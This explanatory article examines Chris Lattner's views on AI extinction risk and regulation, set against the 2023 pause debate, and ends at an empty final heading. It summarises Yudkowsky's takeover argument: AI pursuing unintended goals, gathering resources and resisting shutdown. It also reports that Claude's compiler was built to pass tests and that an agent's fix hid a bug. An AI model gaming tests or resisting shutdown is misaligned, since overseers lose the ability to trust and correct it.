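# Chris Lattner's views on AI doom and AI regulation

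## Who is Chris Lattner, and what was the AI risk debate in 2023?

Chris Lattner (born 1978) is an American software engineer. He created LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, and Swift, a programming language that millions of iPhone developers use. In 2022 he co-founded Modular, which makes software for running AI models. In the spring of 2023, researchers and executives were publicly debating whether AI posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and whether governments should make AI companies slow down. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Chris Lattner* (2023), Lattner said that he spends no time thinking about machines killing everyone, and that he wants the benefits of the technology to arrive faster.

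### A career in compilers

A processor can carry out only very simple instructions, written in a numeric code specific to its design. People write programs in languages such as C++ or Swift, and a compiler translates these programs into that code. Supporting five languages on six kinds of chip would take thirty translators if each pair needed its own. LLVM avoids this by using a common form in the middle. Each language needs one translator into the common form and each chip needs one out of it, so eleven are enough. Improving the middle stage also improves the results for every language.

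Lattner started the LLVM compiler project in late 2000 as a graduate student at the University of Illinois. *Chris Lattner's Homepage* recounts how the rest of his career grew out of it. At Apple, where he worked from July 2005 to January 2017, he started Clang, an LLVM-based compiler for C and related languages. In July 2010 he began work on the Swift programming language, at first in secret. iOS, Android and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips, now rely on his compiler projects.

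Lattner said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he left Apple "to do AI". In early 2017 he ran the team behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, for about five months. From August 2017 to January 2020 he worked at Google on TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, and helped bring Google's own AI chips, the TPUs, to market. He also led the creation of MLIR, a successor to LLVM's approach that suits the many unusual chips people use to run AI. He then spent two years at the chip-design company SiFive. In January 2022 he and Tim Davis launched Modular, with Lattner as chief executive.

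### What Modular sells

Modular's business is AI infrastructure, the software and hardware used to train and run AI models. Researchers usually describe a model in a library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, which breaks it into basic operations. For each operation, someone has to write a kernel, a small, fast program that suits the chip in use. Lattner told Fridman that these libraries had grown to about 2,000 operations, while every large company seemed to be announcing new chips. A firm that has tuned its software for one maker's chips therefore has to do a lot of rewriting to use another's.

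Modular's answer is a programming language and an engine. The language, Mojo, looks like Python, which most AI researchers already know, but gives the control over hardware that fast kernels require. The engine, which Modular later sold under the name MAX, runs underneath TensorFlow and PyTorch, so customers can keep the models they have. According to Evertiq's *Qualcomm acquires AI software company Modular* (2026), developers can build AI and deploy it on different hardware without rewriting the code for each kind.

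Qualcomm, which designs the chips in many smartphones, agreed to buy Modular in June 2026. Law360's *Qualcomm To Acquire AI Software Startup Modular For $3.9B* put the all-stock deal at more than $3.9 billion. When the purchase closed in July, Qualcomm (2026) made Lattner its Executive Vice President of Advanced AI Software and Platforms and promised to keep Mojo, MAX and the Modular Cloud service going. Modular told its users that Davis had become its general manager.

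Most of the risk debate is about companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. Lattner's company, Modular, supplies tools to people who build and run models. But on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lattner pointed out that the companies training large models spend much of their time writing kernels by hand, and asked how much faster they could progress if they didn't have to. Speeding up AI development was part of what he was selling, which is relevant when weighing his opinion of its dangers.

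Lattner's expertise has limits here too. The academic papers listed in his résumé, *Chris Lattner*, are nearly all about compilers, memory and programming languages, and none is about whether people can control advanced AI. He knows very well how AI systems run, but he comes to the question of extinction as an informed engineer from a neighbouring field.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It was a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can write text and code. GPT-4 was so much better than its predecessors that many people revised their ideas about how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Fridman told Lattner that the size of the leap made for "a nervousness".

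The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a temporary stop to training more powerful AI models. The letter, dated 22 March, became news on 29 March, two weeks after the release, and is the best-known of these calls, or "pause proposals". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

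The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. Work on existing models could continue, and the signers said explicitly that they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. They also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

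The signers worried about propaganda and job losses as well as extinction. The letter mentions those two first, and someone could have signed it for those reasons alone. Fortune noted that the signers did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. This is a serious gap, because a lab that secretly kept training would gain on the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for some twenty years, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lower that cap over the years, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. After some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, he added a clarification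 that he was not. Fridman brought up Yudkowsky when he asked Lattner about AI's dangers.

Most of the argument for AI doom is in Yudkowsky's essay. Companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than people. Engineers don't write such a system's goals directly. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs look right, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. So it may end up pursuing something its makers never wanted. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and much harder to reach after being switched off, so a capable system has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. It doesn't need to hate people or be conscious to do this. If it is also far more capable than the people opposing it, they lose, as Yudkowsky says a ten-year-old would lose at chess to Stockfish 15, a leading chess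 program. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because everyone would be dead.

Yudkowsky considers that outcome close to certain under anything like present conditions, but a person can be far less confident and still take the argument seriously. Someone might think there is an even chance that AI will far surpass people, an even chance that its goals will go wrong if it does, and the same again that it will then try to take control and that it will succeed. Together these give about a six percent chance of the outcome Yudkowsky fears. The numbers are only an illustration, but no regulator would license a power station with a six percent chance of disaster. A sceptic can dispute any single step, and sceptics usually question the speed of progress and the assumption that engineers won't learn enough from weaker systems first.

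The debate reached the US Senate on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a judiciary subcommittee and asked for regulation of his own industry. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his proposal for a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, with internal and external testing before release. He called government intervention "critical" for reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He also wanted a new federal agency to issue the licences. Two years later, however, he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

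Anyone who proposes licences for powerful models has to say which models count as powerful. Lawmakers have since tended to use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply to a model. Licensing also raises the entrenchment argument, the claim that heavy regulation protects large companies because small ones cannot afford to comply. This argument was especially forceful when the head of the leading AI company was asking for the rules. People who make it fear concentration, where only a few companies can build or run the most capable AI. They often also worry that a strict licensing system could end up forbidding open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot supervise every user or recall it after release.

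On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the signatories. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy for people who disagreed about pauses and licences to sign together. The list of signatories made it harder to claim that only outsiders feared extinction.

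### What Lattner has said, and when

Fridman released his conversation with Lattner on 2 June, three days after the extinction statement. They almost certainly recorded it before the statement came out, so Lattner's remarks were probably not a reply to Hinton and the other signatories. During the conversation Lattner says "here we are, two weeks after launch", and he dates Modular's product launch to 2 May. He also mentions a Mojo keyword that his team had already renamed after users complained, and the release notes of Mojo (2023) list that change under 11 May. That puts the recording around the middle of May, when the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay were about seven weeks old. Altman testified exactly two weeks after the launch, so he may or may not have spoken before the recording.

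The discussion of danger lasts just under four minutes, from 3:27:50 to 3:31:44 by the timestamps on the Lex Fridman Podcast website. It comes near the end of a conversation of more than three and a half hours, most of it about programming languages. During it, neither man mentions the pause letter, licences or any other regulation. Lattner touches on AGI, cost and technology diffusion, the spread of a technology from first demonstration to everyday use. His remark about concentration comes a little later, in answer to a question about the future of programming.

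Lattner lists 24 talks, panels and interviews between that episode and September 2025. Judging by their titles and his descriptions, none is about AI risk or regulation. They are about chips, compilers and starting companies, though some relate to problems he does care about. On Signals and Threads, a podcast from the trading firm Jane Street, he said he wanted an ecosystem "where one vendor doesn't control everything". *Build to Last* (2025), an interview published by the teaching project fast.ai, is about AI-written code and whether programmers who rely on it still understand their own software.

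The fullest statement on AI policy to come out of Modular is co-founder Tim Davis's essay against broad regulation. Lattner was running the company at the time and may well have agreed with all of it, but he has not publicly endorsed its arguments.

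## Why does Lattner not worry about an AI catastrophe?

Lattner told Fridman he was not worried because he did not expect AGI soon, thought cost and human habit would slow the technology down, and saw no use in worrying about a disaster that would kill him. Some months later he added that people already live among minds smarter than their own. He made most of these points in passing and never developed them into a full argument.

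### AGI "next year"

The subject came up after Fridman joked that Modular's software might one day run "our AI overlords" and Lattner answered that AGI should be written in Mojo. Fridman then mentioned Yudkowsky's fears and asked whether Lattner thinks about the good and bad that could come from deploying AI at scale.

Lattner replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had thought about it a lot. He said the problem has many parts, from job displacement to Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. His first forecast was "I'm not super optimistic about AGI being solved next year." By saying "optimistic", Lattner was talking about AGI as a goal engineers might fail to reach, whereas Yudkowsky is afraid that they will reach it.

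He was right about 2024, when nobody built AGI. But this was a very safe forecast, and it does little to answer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so someone who expects it in fifteen years can accept every step. Lattner gave Fridman no longer-term estimate.

He went further in an interview for Analytics India Magazine's *Chris Lattner on Ending AI Suffering*. It dates from around the turn of 2023–24, since he talks about 2023 as over and predicts what 2024 will bring. He said he spends no time worrying about AGI, and that AI is a long way from replacing the world's human capability. He had "major questions" about how much computing power that would take and didn't think the technology was "on the cusp".

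That claim is harder to judge. In its favour, current models still do a lot of ordinary work less well than good professionals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard.

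Some forecasters, however, now think AGI is close. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) has since moved the group's forecasts earlier. Its authors all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

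Those are only forecasts, and they come from people who have expected AGI early for some time. The evaluation group METR has also used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models are improving (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, November 2026). On well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR thinks AI's help with the research probably explains most of the difference.

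This is one company and one kind of task. In *The Claude C Compiler*, an essay about a compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote, Lattner (2026) says that AI coding systems excel when success is clear and easy to check. So METR's figure may overstate progress on vaguer work. Still, if the AI Futures forecast is roughly right, the "long way" Lattner described will have taken about four years.

He was still calm in that essay. "We're not in the end of times, but this also isn't just hype", he wrote, and he told everyone to take a deep breath. But the essay was about AI and software engineering, and he didn't return to the question of extinction.

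### Cost as a brake

When Fridman remarked on Lattner's "Zen-like calm", Lattner agreed that GPT-4 was a huge leap and was sure that "GPT-5 and 7 and 19" would be too. But the models were becoming much more expensive to run, and he thought the expense of running and training them might eventually slow things down.

A few minutes later, Lattner mentioned $100 million as a possible price for training a model. If, for illustration, each generation cost three times as much as the last, the fifth successor would cost about $24 billion and the eighth about $650 billion. Eventually nobody could pay for the next model, and further progress would require cheaper methods or better chips.

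Expense has done little to slow AI so far. Training did become much more expensive, as Lattner expected, but the companies kept finding the money. He was wrong about the price of using the models, at least per unit of text. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models work with, and $60 for it to write a million. In August 2025 it charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, a better model. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of solving a hard problem has fallen by less than these prices suggest.

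Lattner was also working to weaken it. Modular's business was making AI run faster on more kinds of chips, and according to his résumé, one of the company's founding bets was that running models would matter more than training them. By 2026 he was writing about a world in which the cost of implementing software approaches zero.

If cost had slowed AI as much as Lattner expected, the problem of controlling a very capable system would have come later, but it would not have gone away. The extra years could still have been valuable if researchers had used them to work on the problem.

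### "Then I'll be dead"

Lattner said in an aside that he spends no time thinking about Skynet, because "if Skynet takes over and kills us all, then I'll be dead". He said there are other things to worry about, so "I'll focus and not worry about that one."

This is more or less a joke, and treating it as a considered position would be unfair. But some people offer the thought seriously, and it has a long history. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we are no longer there. If he was right, there is no point in dreading being dead, but there may still be a point in staying alive.

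Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there is a one percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and that some precaution would cut this to half a percent. The expected number of deaths is 80 million (eight billion times 0.01) without the precaution and 40 million with it, so the precaution saves 40 million lives on average. It also cuts Lattner's own chance of dying this way from one in 100 to one in 200. The fact that nobody would be around to regret the disaster isn't a reason to skip the precaution, because it is true with or without the precaution.

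The same reasoning would also justify skipping precautions that people should take. A driver who dies because his brakes failed won't regret missing the inspection, but he should still have the brakes inspected. The reasoning also fails for existential catastrophes that would leave survivors in a permanently ruined world, because those survivors could regret it.

A kinder and probably more accurate reading is that Lattner focuses his limited attention where he thinks he can make a difference. A compiler engineer helps nobody by losing sleep over an AI catastrophe. Most people treat nuclear war the same way, and it is a sensible rule for one person's peace of mind.

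This rule about where to direct one's attention works less well for someone in Lattner's position. He ran a company whose tools were meant to speed up AI development, and he could reach a far larger audience than most engineers can, so he had a small influence over the risk. The rule also doesn't show how large the danger is. Lattner never told Fridman that an AI takeover was impossible, or even unlikely.

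Lattner's reference to Skynet also makes the fear easier to dismiss. In the films, Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks people out of hostility. Fridman had asked about Yudkowsky, whose argument doesn't require an AI to be self-aware or hostile.

### Slow people and late taxis

Lattner saw people as the bigger limit on how fast AI would spread. "AI moves quickly, but humans move slowly", he said, and he expected AI to take time to roll out, "just like any technology diffusion". He wasn't even very worried about self-driving cars putting taxi drivers out of work, and he reminded Fridman that autonomous driving was supposed to have arrived by 2020.

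Lattner knew about that missed deadline firsthand. In Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley*, a conversation recorded in December 2023, he recalled that his job at Tesla was to make the cars "fully-self-driving by the end of 2017". When Tesla hired him in January 2017, Inverse reported that others in the industry thought 2020, the date he later quoted to Fridman, was more realistic.

According to Lattner's résumé, his team shipped seven major releases in five months, with features such as automatic lane changes, parking and emergency braking. This work brought Autopilot on Tesla's new hardware roughly level with the version on the old hardware, but full self-driving was still a long way off. Someone who had been through this could easily come to distrust confident timetables.

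Events since then have mostly supported him on cars. Six years after 2020, driverless taxis are in service and appear quite safe, but most taxi drivers still have their jobs. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Uber alone handles more than thirty million trips and deliveries a day worldwide. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. But on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

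Fridman objected that cars belong to the physical world, while software built on LLMs could reach millions of devices almost at once, and its effect on civilization could be "truly transformative". This is a good objection, because developers can release a chatbot without building a fleet or applying for a road permit.

Lattner did not really answer this question on the podcast, but he later gave an answer to Analytics India Magazine. He called 2023 "the year of the language model demo" and said that there had been a lot of thin products built around ChatGPT, and that their impact was "pretty low". In other words, millions of people can try a tool long before it changes how they work. He expected generative AI to get into real products in 2024, and it did appear in phones, search engines and office software that year.

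Lattner gives better evidence for slow adoption in his 2026 essay. He writes that "organizations rarely transform just because better tools exist", and cites a CircleCI report in which the most productive five percent of software teams had nearly doubled their output in a year, while the bottom half had stagnated. Presumably most of these teams could have bought much the same AI tools.

One of his own forecasts failed because he forgot this lesson. In the conversation that Newcomer published, he predicted that Apple would bring Siri, its voice assistant, up to ChatGPT's level by the end of 2024. Instead, Apple let Siri pass questions on to ChatGPT in December 2024, and the following March it postponed its own improved version. His prediction that Tesla would stay behind Waymo was more accurate. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers only in June 2025, years after Waymo opened a driverless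 service to the public.

So slow diffusion is the best supported of Lattner's reasons, and it is a good answer to people who expect mass unemployment within a year or two. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky well, because a system could escape its makers' control once a single developer had trained and run it, even if the public hadn't adopted it. Developers are also the quickest adopters, if METR is right that AI's help with research explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

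Lattner seems to have seen at least part of this. His sentence about the bigger limiter is tangled, but the natural reading is that people's slowness will hold AI back "outside of" a Skynet takeover.

Slow adaptation can also be a reason to worry. Legislators, regulators and safety engineers adapt slowly, like other people, so if the technology moves quickly, it may become dangerous before they have worked out what to do about it.

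### Destroy us or "unlock" us?

In response to Fridman's point about software, Lattner said that he, like Fridman, is an optimist about human civilization. He said some people ask whether AI will destroy us all and how to prevent that, but he prefers to ask whether it will "unlock us all". For example, it might spare him the repetitive parts of programming. He said technologies like this have improved people's lives, and he wants that to happen faster.

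History partly supports Lattner, since most new technologies have frightened some people and most have done more good than harm. But his two questions are compatible. The same technology could take over the dull parts of programming and later escape its makers' control, and someone who badly wants the benefits has more reason to prevent a disaster that would end them. Airlines carry billions of passengers a year partly because engineers spent decades studying how planes crash.

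The exchange on danger ended before either man reached the central questions in Yudkowsky's argument, such as whether engineers can give a system the goals they intend, or whether a capable system would resist being switched off. Lattner forecast how soon AGI would come and how fast AI would spread, but he gave no opinion on whether people could control it.

### Smarter people, and organisations as superintelligence

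Lattner told Analytics India Magazine that people worry about what happens when a computer is smarter than us, but we are already surrounded by people who are smarter than us. "At least I am", he added. He said superintelligence already exists in "federated groups of humans with shared goals", which have been around for hundreds of years and are where progress comes from.

The comparison has some merit. No single person can design a modern processor or run a hospital, yet organisations do both every day, and ordinary people live alongside them without being wiped out. The comparison also implies that a takeover would require more than outsmarting one person. An AI a little smarter than the smartest human would face governments, armies and companies with millions of members, many of them using AI of their own.

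The first half of the comparison is weaker. A clever colleague is only slightly cleverer than the rest of the office, and Yudkowsky is worried about a much larger gap. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky's analogy of builders who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be. The builders have nothing against the ants, but the ants die anyway. Newport finds sloppy thinking and hyperbole in Yudkowsky's case, and one can certainly doubt that such a gap will ever develop. But if it does, experience with clever colleagues won't be much of a guide.

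Organisations are easier to cope with than AI systems because they act and grow slowly. Their members have to talk to each other, which takes up much of the time in a company of ten thousand. Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, while copying a trained model takes minutes, and each copy starts with everything the original knew. An AI as capable as one good engineer could therefore quickly become a workforce of thousands. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, raises the related problem of whether anyone could build a system exactly as intelligent as a human.

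The members of an organisation are also human. They need air, food and sleep, and they want their children to live. They can leak a plan, refuse an order or resign. A general who wants to do something monstrous needs thousands of people to cooperate, and sometimes they won't. Copies of one AI system might have none of these limits, and if the original has a bad goal, every copy has it too.

Organisations have not always been safe, even with human members. Federated groups of humans with shared goals also fought two world wars. Other groups of about the same ability eventually stopped the worst of them, but it isn't clear who would stop a system that had become more capable than everyone else.

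Lattner's doubts about computing power concern a real limit. Copies of a model need chips to run on, so a lab with hardware for a thousand copies can't run a million, however quickly it can duplicate the file. Lattner understands this limit far better than most people in the debate. How long it lasts depends on how many chips the industry builds and how efficiently software uses them, and improving that efficiency has been his job since 2022.

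## Which problems with AI does he take seriously?

A few minutes after he set Skynet aside on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lattner said he was "a little bit concerned" about who could afford to train AI models. Big companies were spending huge sums and pushing AI forward quickly, he said, but if training a model costs $100 million, or even $100 billion, "very few people in the world" will be able to do it. In later interviews he has sounded more worried, mostly about code that nobody understands and the industry's dependence on one chipmaker.

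### Who can afford to build AI?

Lattner's remedy for concentration is better tools, and his example is radiology. Researchers have trained models to find signs of disease in medical scans, but building and deploying such a system requires expertise in both radiology and AI, which few people have. If using AI were more like programming in Python, which he thinks almost everyone can learn, a radiologist could build a tool for a condition too rare to interest a large company. He expects that many people who build such tools won't think of themselves as programmers, just as people who write Excel formulas usually don't.

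Lattner has seen better tools bring more people into programming before. In Refactoring Podcast's *Every Engineer Is a Manager Now* (April 2026), he recalled that Objective-C, the older language for iPhone apps, was powerful in expert hands but kept other people out. Swift, he said, "massively multiplied" the number who could build apps. He thinks ten or a hundred times as many people should be programming GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI.

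This is a good answer for the radiologist. She doesn't need to train one of the largest models. She can adapt an existing model to her scans. Much of the cost is expert time, so tools that save it help her a lot.

Better software is a poor answer for anyone hoping to compete with the largest labs, where chips and electricity are a much bigger part of the bill. Suppose it doubles the work each chip can do. A $100 million training run would then cost $50 million, which is still far more than a university department can afford. A lab that already had $100 million would probably spend all of it and train its next model with twice as much computation. The newcomer could train a model like last year's for less money, but still couldn't afford to train one as good as the best.

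Modular's products were also aimed more at running models than at training them. When Ron Minsky asked him about this in Signals and Threads' *Why ML Needs a New Programming Language* (2025), Lattner said that MAX serves LLMs at high speed and that another product, Mammoth, manages clusters of machines.

Open-weight models probably help small builders more than faster software does, because someone else has already paid for the training. But those builders still depend on the few companies that can afford to train a strong model and are willing to publish it. Lattner described much the same situation on the Refactoring Podcast, where he said a few "pretty legit amazing teams" build the leading models and everybody else builds on top of them. He would like AI to become "just another programming paradigm", available to a research group of five people or someone writing a watch app.

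### Output that has to be correct

Fridman asked whether a compiler might one day have an LLM inside it. Lattner thought this would be very expensive, and he brought up hallucinations, the false or invented output LLMs sometimes produce. He said they "work in your favor" in brainstorming or creative writing but are a problem in code that a company is about to ship.

Lattner pointed to research on systems that produce "things that feel like proofs". An ordinary test checks a program's results on a few inputs, while a proof covers every possible input. The difference matters a lot in his field because a faulty compiler can silently break other people's correctly written programs.

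He also saw the problem that someone has to tell the machine what they want. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Lattner suggested that an LLM might write the specification and another kind of network might write the code. Somebody would still have to check that the specification is right.

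Lattner examined a real case, the compiler that Claude wrote, in his February 2026 essay. He spent some time reading the compiler's full history, which Anthropic had released. He was impressed that an AI system had kept a large piece of software coherent across all its parts, and he compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than compiling programs in general. The compiler's list of reported bugs appeared to confirm that it did worse on code outside its test suite. The tests were an incomplete specification, like the one for the sorting program.

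He also saw "nothing novel" in the design. He argued that AI is weaker at inventing things, because nobody has a test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet. He was judging one program from early 2026, and his judgement may already be out of date if METR's estimate of recent progress at Anthropic is right. The problem of gaps in a specification will last longer, because more capable models, though better at doing what their makers meant, are also better at finding ways to pass a test without doing what was meant.

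Some critics objected that Claude had learned its compiler design from LLVM and GCC, an older open-source compiler. Lattner found this "ridiculous", since he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. He took the legal question of copying more seriously, because parts of Claude's compiler closely resembled existing files and nobody can yet say when learning becomes copying. He told the Refactoring Podcast about someone in the LLVM community who had used AI agents to reverse-engineer a company's proprietary tools, against their licence, and clone much of their functionality. He thinks copyright in its present form is already obsolete for software, and that companies whose competitive advantage is proprietary code are "20 years out of date". Modular's compiler was still closed-source when he said this, although he was promising to open much more of the company's code.

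### Code that nobody understands

By October 2025 Lattner was worried about AI's effect on programmers' habits. "Software craftsmanship is the thing that AI code threatens", he told Jeremy Howard, the founder of fast.ai, in *Build to Last*.

He gave the example of a senior engineer who received a bug report and let an AI agent look for a fix. The agent's change made the symptom disappear, but it was completely wrong, and merging it would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand. The engineer knew better than to merge it, and Lattner's company reviews its code anyway. But he was alarmed by the attitude of "I'm not even going to try to understand what's going on."

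Understanding the code matters because useful software lasts for years. Lattner's example is the Linux kernel, which many people have been able to change for decades only because someone looks after its overall design. A team that has merged a thousand changes without understanding them will struggle to make the next one safely.

AI-written tests can add to the problem. Programmers dislike writing unit tests, small automatic checks on parts of a program, so they may be tempted to have an AI write hundreds. But a test may check an accidental detail of how the code works today. When someone later improves the design, the test fails although nothing is wrong, and someone has to resolve the failure. Lattner sees verbose code as a "huge liability" and thinks the number of lines an AI has written is a "completely useless metric".

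Lattner reports modest gains from AI in his own work. He told Howard in *Build to Last* that it makes him perhaps five or ten times as productive on prototypes, but only 10 to 20 percent more productive on production code. Six months later he said the tools had become far more reliable and pleasant to use, but he put his gain at 10 to 15 percent. These are guesses about his own work, and he says less experienced programmers gain much more. The low figure makes sense because, as Lattner says, writing code is only a small part of making software, and most of the work is deciding what to build and dealing with other people. If writing code takes a fifth of an engineer's time, for instance, an AI that does all of it instantly makes the engineer only 25 percent more productive.

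The same gap explains his impatience with demos. He dismissed 2023 as a year of demos, and in April 2026 he told his staff that an amazing demo "is actually not success". To him, success is code that ships in a product. He had seen people, some of them not professional engineers, get very excited about something 80 percent finished. The remaining work included tests, integration and making it something the company could support.

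Lattner blames some managers for making this worse. He told the Refactoring Podcast that certain companies push employees to write as much code as possible with agents, and end up with bugs, maintenance problems and "toxic code bases that nobody wants to work with".

In his essay, Lattner also said he expected every Modular employee to adopt AI tools, and he cited the CircleCI figures on output in support. Output is close to the kind of measure he rejects elsewhere, and it is weak evidence that the products got better. As a safeguard, he requires engineers to understand and answer for AI-written work as if they had written it by hand. The rule is sensible, but it gets harder to follow as the amount of code grows, and the senior engineer's bug fix shows how tempting it is to stop reading the code.

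Volunteers on open-source projects have it worse, because they can't choose how much code strangers send them. Lattner, who sits on the board of the LLVM Foundation, says "AI slop is really overrunning a lot of the maintainers", the people who review contributions. Suppose a patch used to take five hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to ten minutes, the contributor can send thirty patches in the same five hours, and the maintainer has thirty hours of reviewing to do.

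Spending time on newcomers used to be a fair exchange for maintainers, because some of those newcomers would become maintainers themselves. Lattner fears that if reviewers are swamped, promising newcomers won't get the attention they deserve, and projects will eventually run short of people. He expects the industry to find new ways of working that solve this, but he didn't say what they would be.

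He also worries about junior engineers, who fear there will be no jobs for them and decide to let AI write everything. He thinks this stops them developing the deep knowledge that would set them apart. He is still hiring new graduates, but he says "everybody is now a manager", because even a beginner has to decide what an AI should do, judge the result and think about who will maintain it.

Lattner thinks one problem is the belief that AGI is about to arrive. He told Howard that he wants AI in all of our lives, but dislikes people making decisions as though AGI were coming tomorrow. Some of them give up learning to program, and they will have lost years if it doesn't come. He admitted in the same answer that he couldn't tell, saying "Maybe it is tomorrow."

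### One company's chips

Nvidia makes the most widely used AI chips, and programmers have spent about twenty years writing for its CUDA system. Other manufacturers have their own systems. Customers want a common software layer, and on Signals and Threads, Lattner attributed the lack of one to incentives rather than misconduct. Nearly all the engineers who know how to write such software work for chip companies. Each company has a new chip to support next year, and AMD is not going to pay its engineers to improve software for Nvidia's.

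Lattner's company, Modular, set out to build a common software layer as a remedy, and it profits from that remedy. Lattner told Minsky that selling a programming language is a very hard business, so the company gives Mojo away and sells services to enterprises that run hundreds or thousands of GPUs. A common layer that everyone relied on would also put its owner in a powerful position, so it matters a lot how open the software is.

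Modular's software was only partly open for most of its history. The company published Mojo's standard library in 2024 and much of MAX in 2025, but kept the compiler closed. According to an answer in the company forum thread *How much does it cost to use Modlar products?*, the earlier terms let commercial users who ran MAX themselves use any number of ordinary processors or Nvidia GPUs for free, but only eight devices of other kinds. This was an odd rule for a company that wanted to reduce Nvidia's dominance, because it made switching to a rival's chips more expensive.

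Modular dropped the device limits in August 2026. On 18 August it released the Mojo compiler and tools under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, according to its post *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* The rest of MAX followed on 22 October as "source available" software, which means the code is public but under more restrictive terms than an open-source licence. In *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*, Modular promises that people can build and sell products with MAX without paying fees. The company says it avoided a fully open licence because chip makers might each develop an incompatible version, which would recreate the problem MAX is supposed to solve. That is a fair concern, though the company also wanted to protect the "long-term sustainability" of MAX.

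By then Modular belonged to Qualcomm, a chip maker. Ten months after blaming the industry's mess on software written inside hardware companies, Lattner was an executive at Qualcomm. When the companies announced the deal, Qualcomm (2026) quoted him as saying it would give Modular the "scale and platform reach to accelerate that mission".

He may be right, at least for now. NAND Research's *ModCon 2026* (2026) describes Qualcomm as betting that giving up some control over its software is the fastest way to challenge CUDA. A company trying to catch up with Nvidia gains when customers can switch chips easily. Modular has also added support for Amazon's and Google's AI chips, which compete with Qualcomm's. Qualcomm's incentive to make switching easy would weaken if it became the leader. Other developers could then carry on with the open version of Mojo, but MAX depends more on its owner's goodwill.

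### Misuse and loss of control

Lattner grants that AI could concentrate power in a few companies, produce unreliable code, overwhelm volunteers and stunt young engineers' careers. He has also mentioned job losses, though without much alarm. He does not appear to have publicly discussed misuse, such as using AI to break into computer systems or help make biological weapons.

This omission matters because his remedy for concentration affects misuse. Tools that let a radiologist build a model without being an AI expert will also help a criminal who isn't one. Wide access may still be right, since its benefits may be much larger and leaving AI to a few companies has dangers of its own, but anyone arguing for it should weigh this risk.

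He has said little about loss of control beyond the Skynet joke, but his remarks on software describe a related problem. Claude's compiler passed its tests without fully doing what a compiler's users need, and the agent's bug fix removed the symptom but not the cause. Yudkowsky's argument begins with the same difficulty of getting a system to pursue what its makers meant. In Lattner's examples, someone could read the code, see the mistake and reject it. Yudkowsky is worried about systems whose mistakes people could not catch in time, and code review offers little protection against those.

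## Does he oppose AI regulation or a pause?

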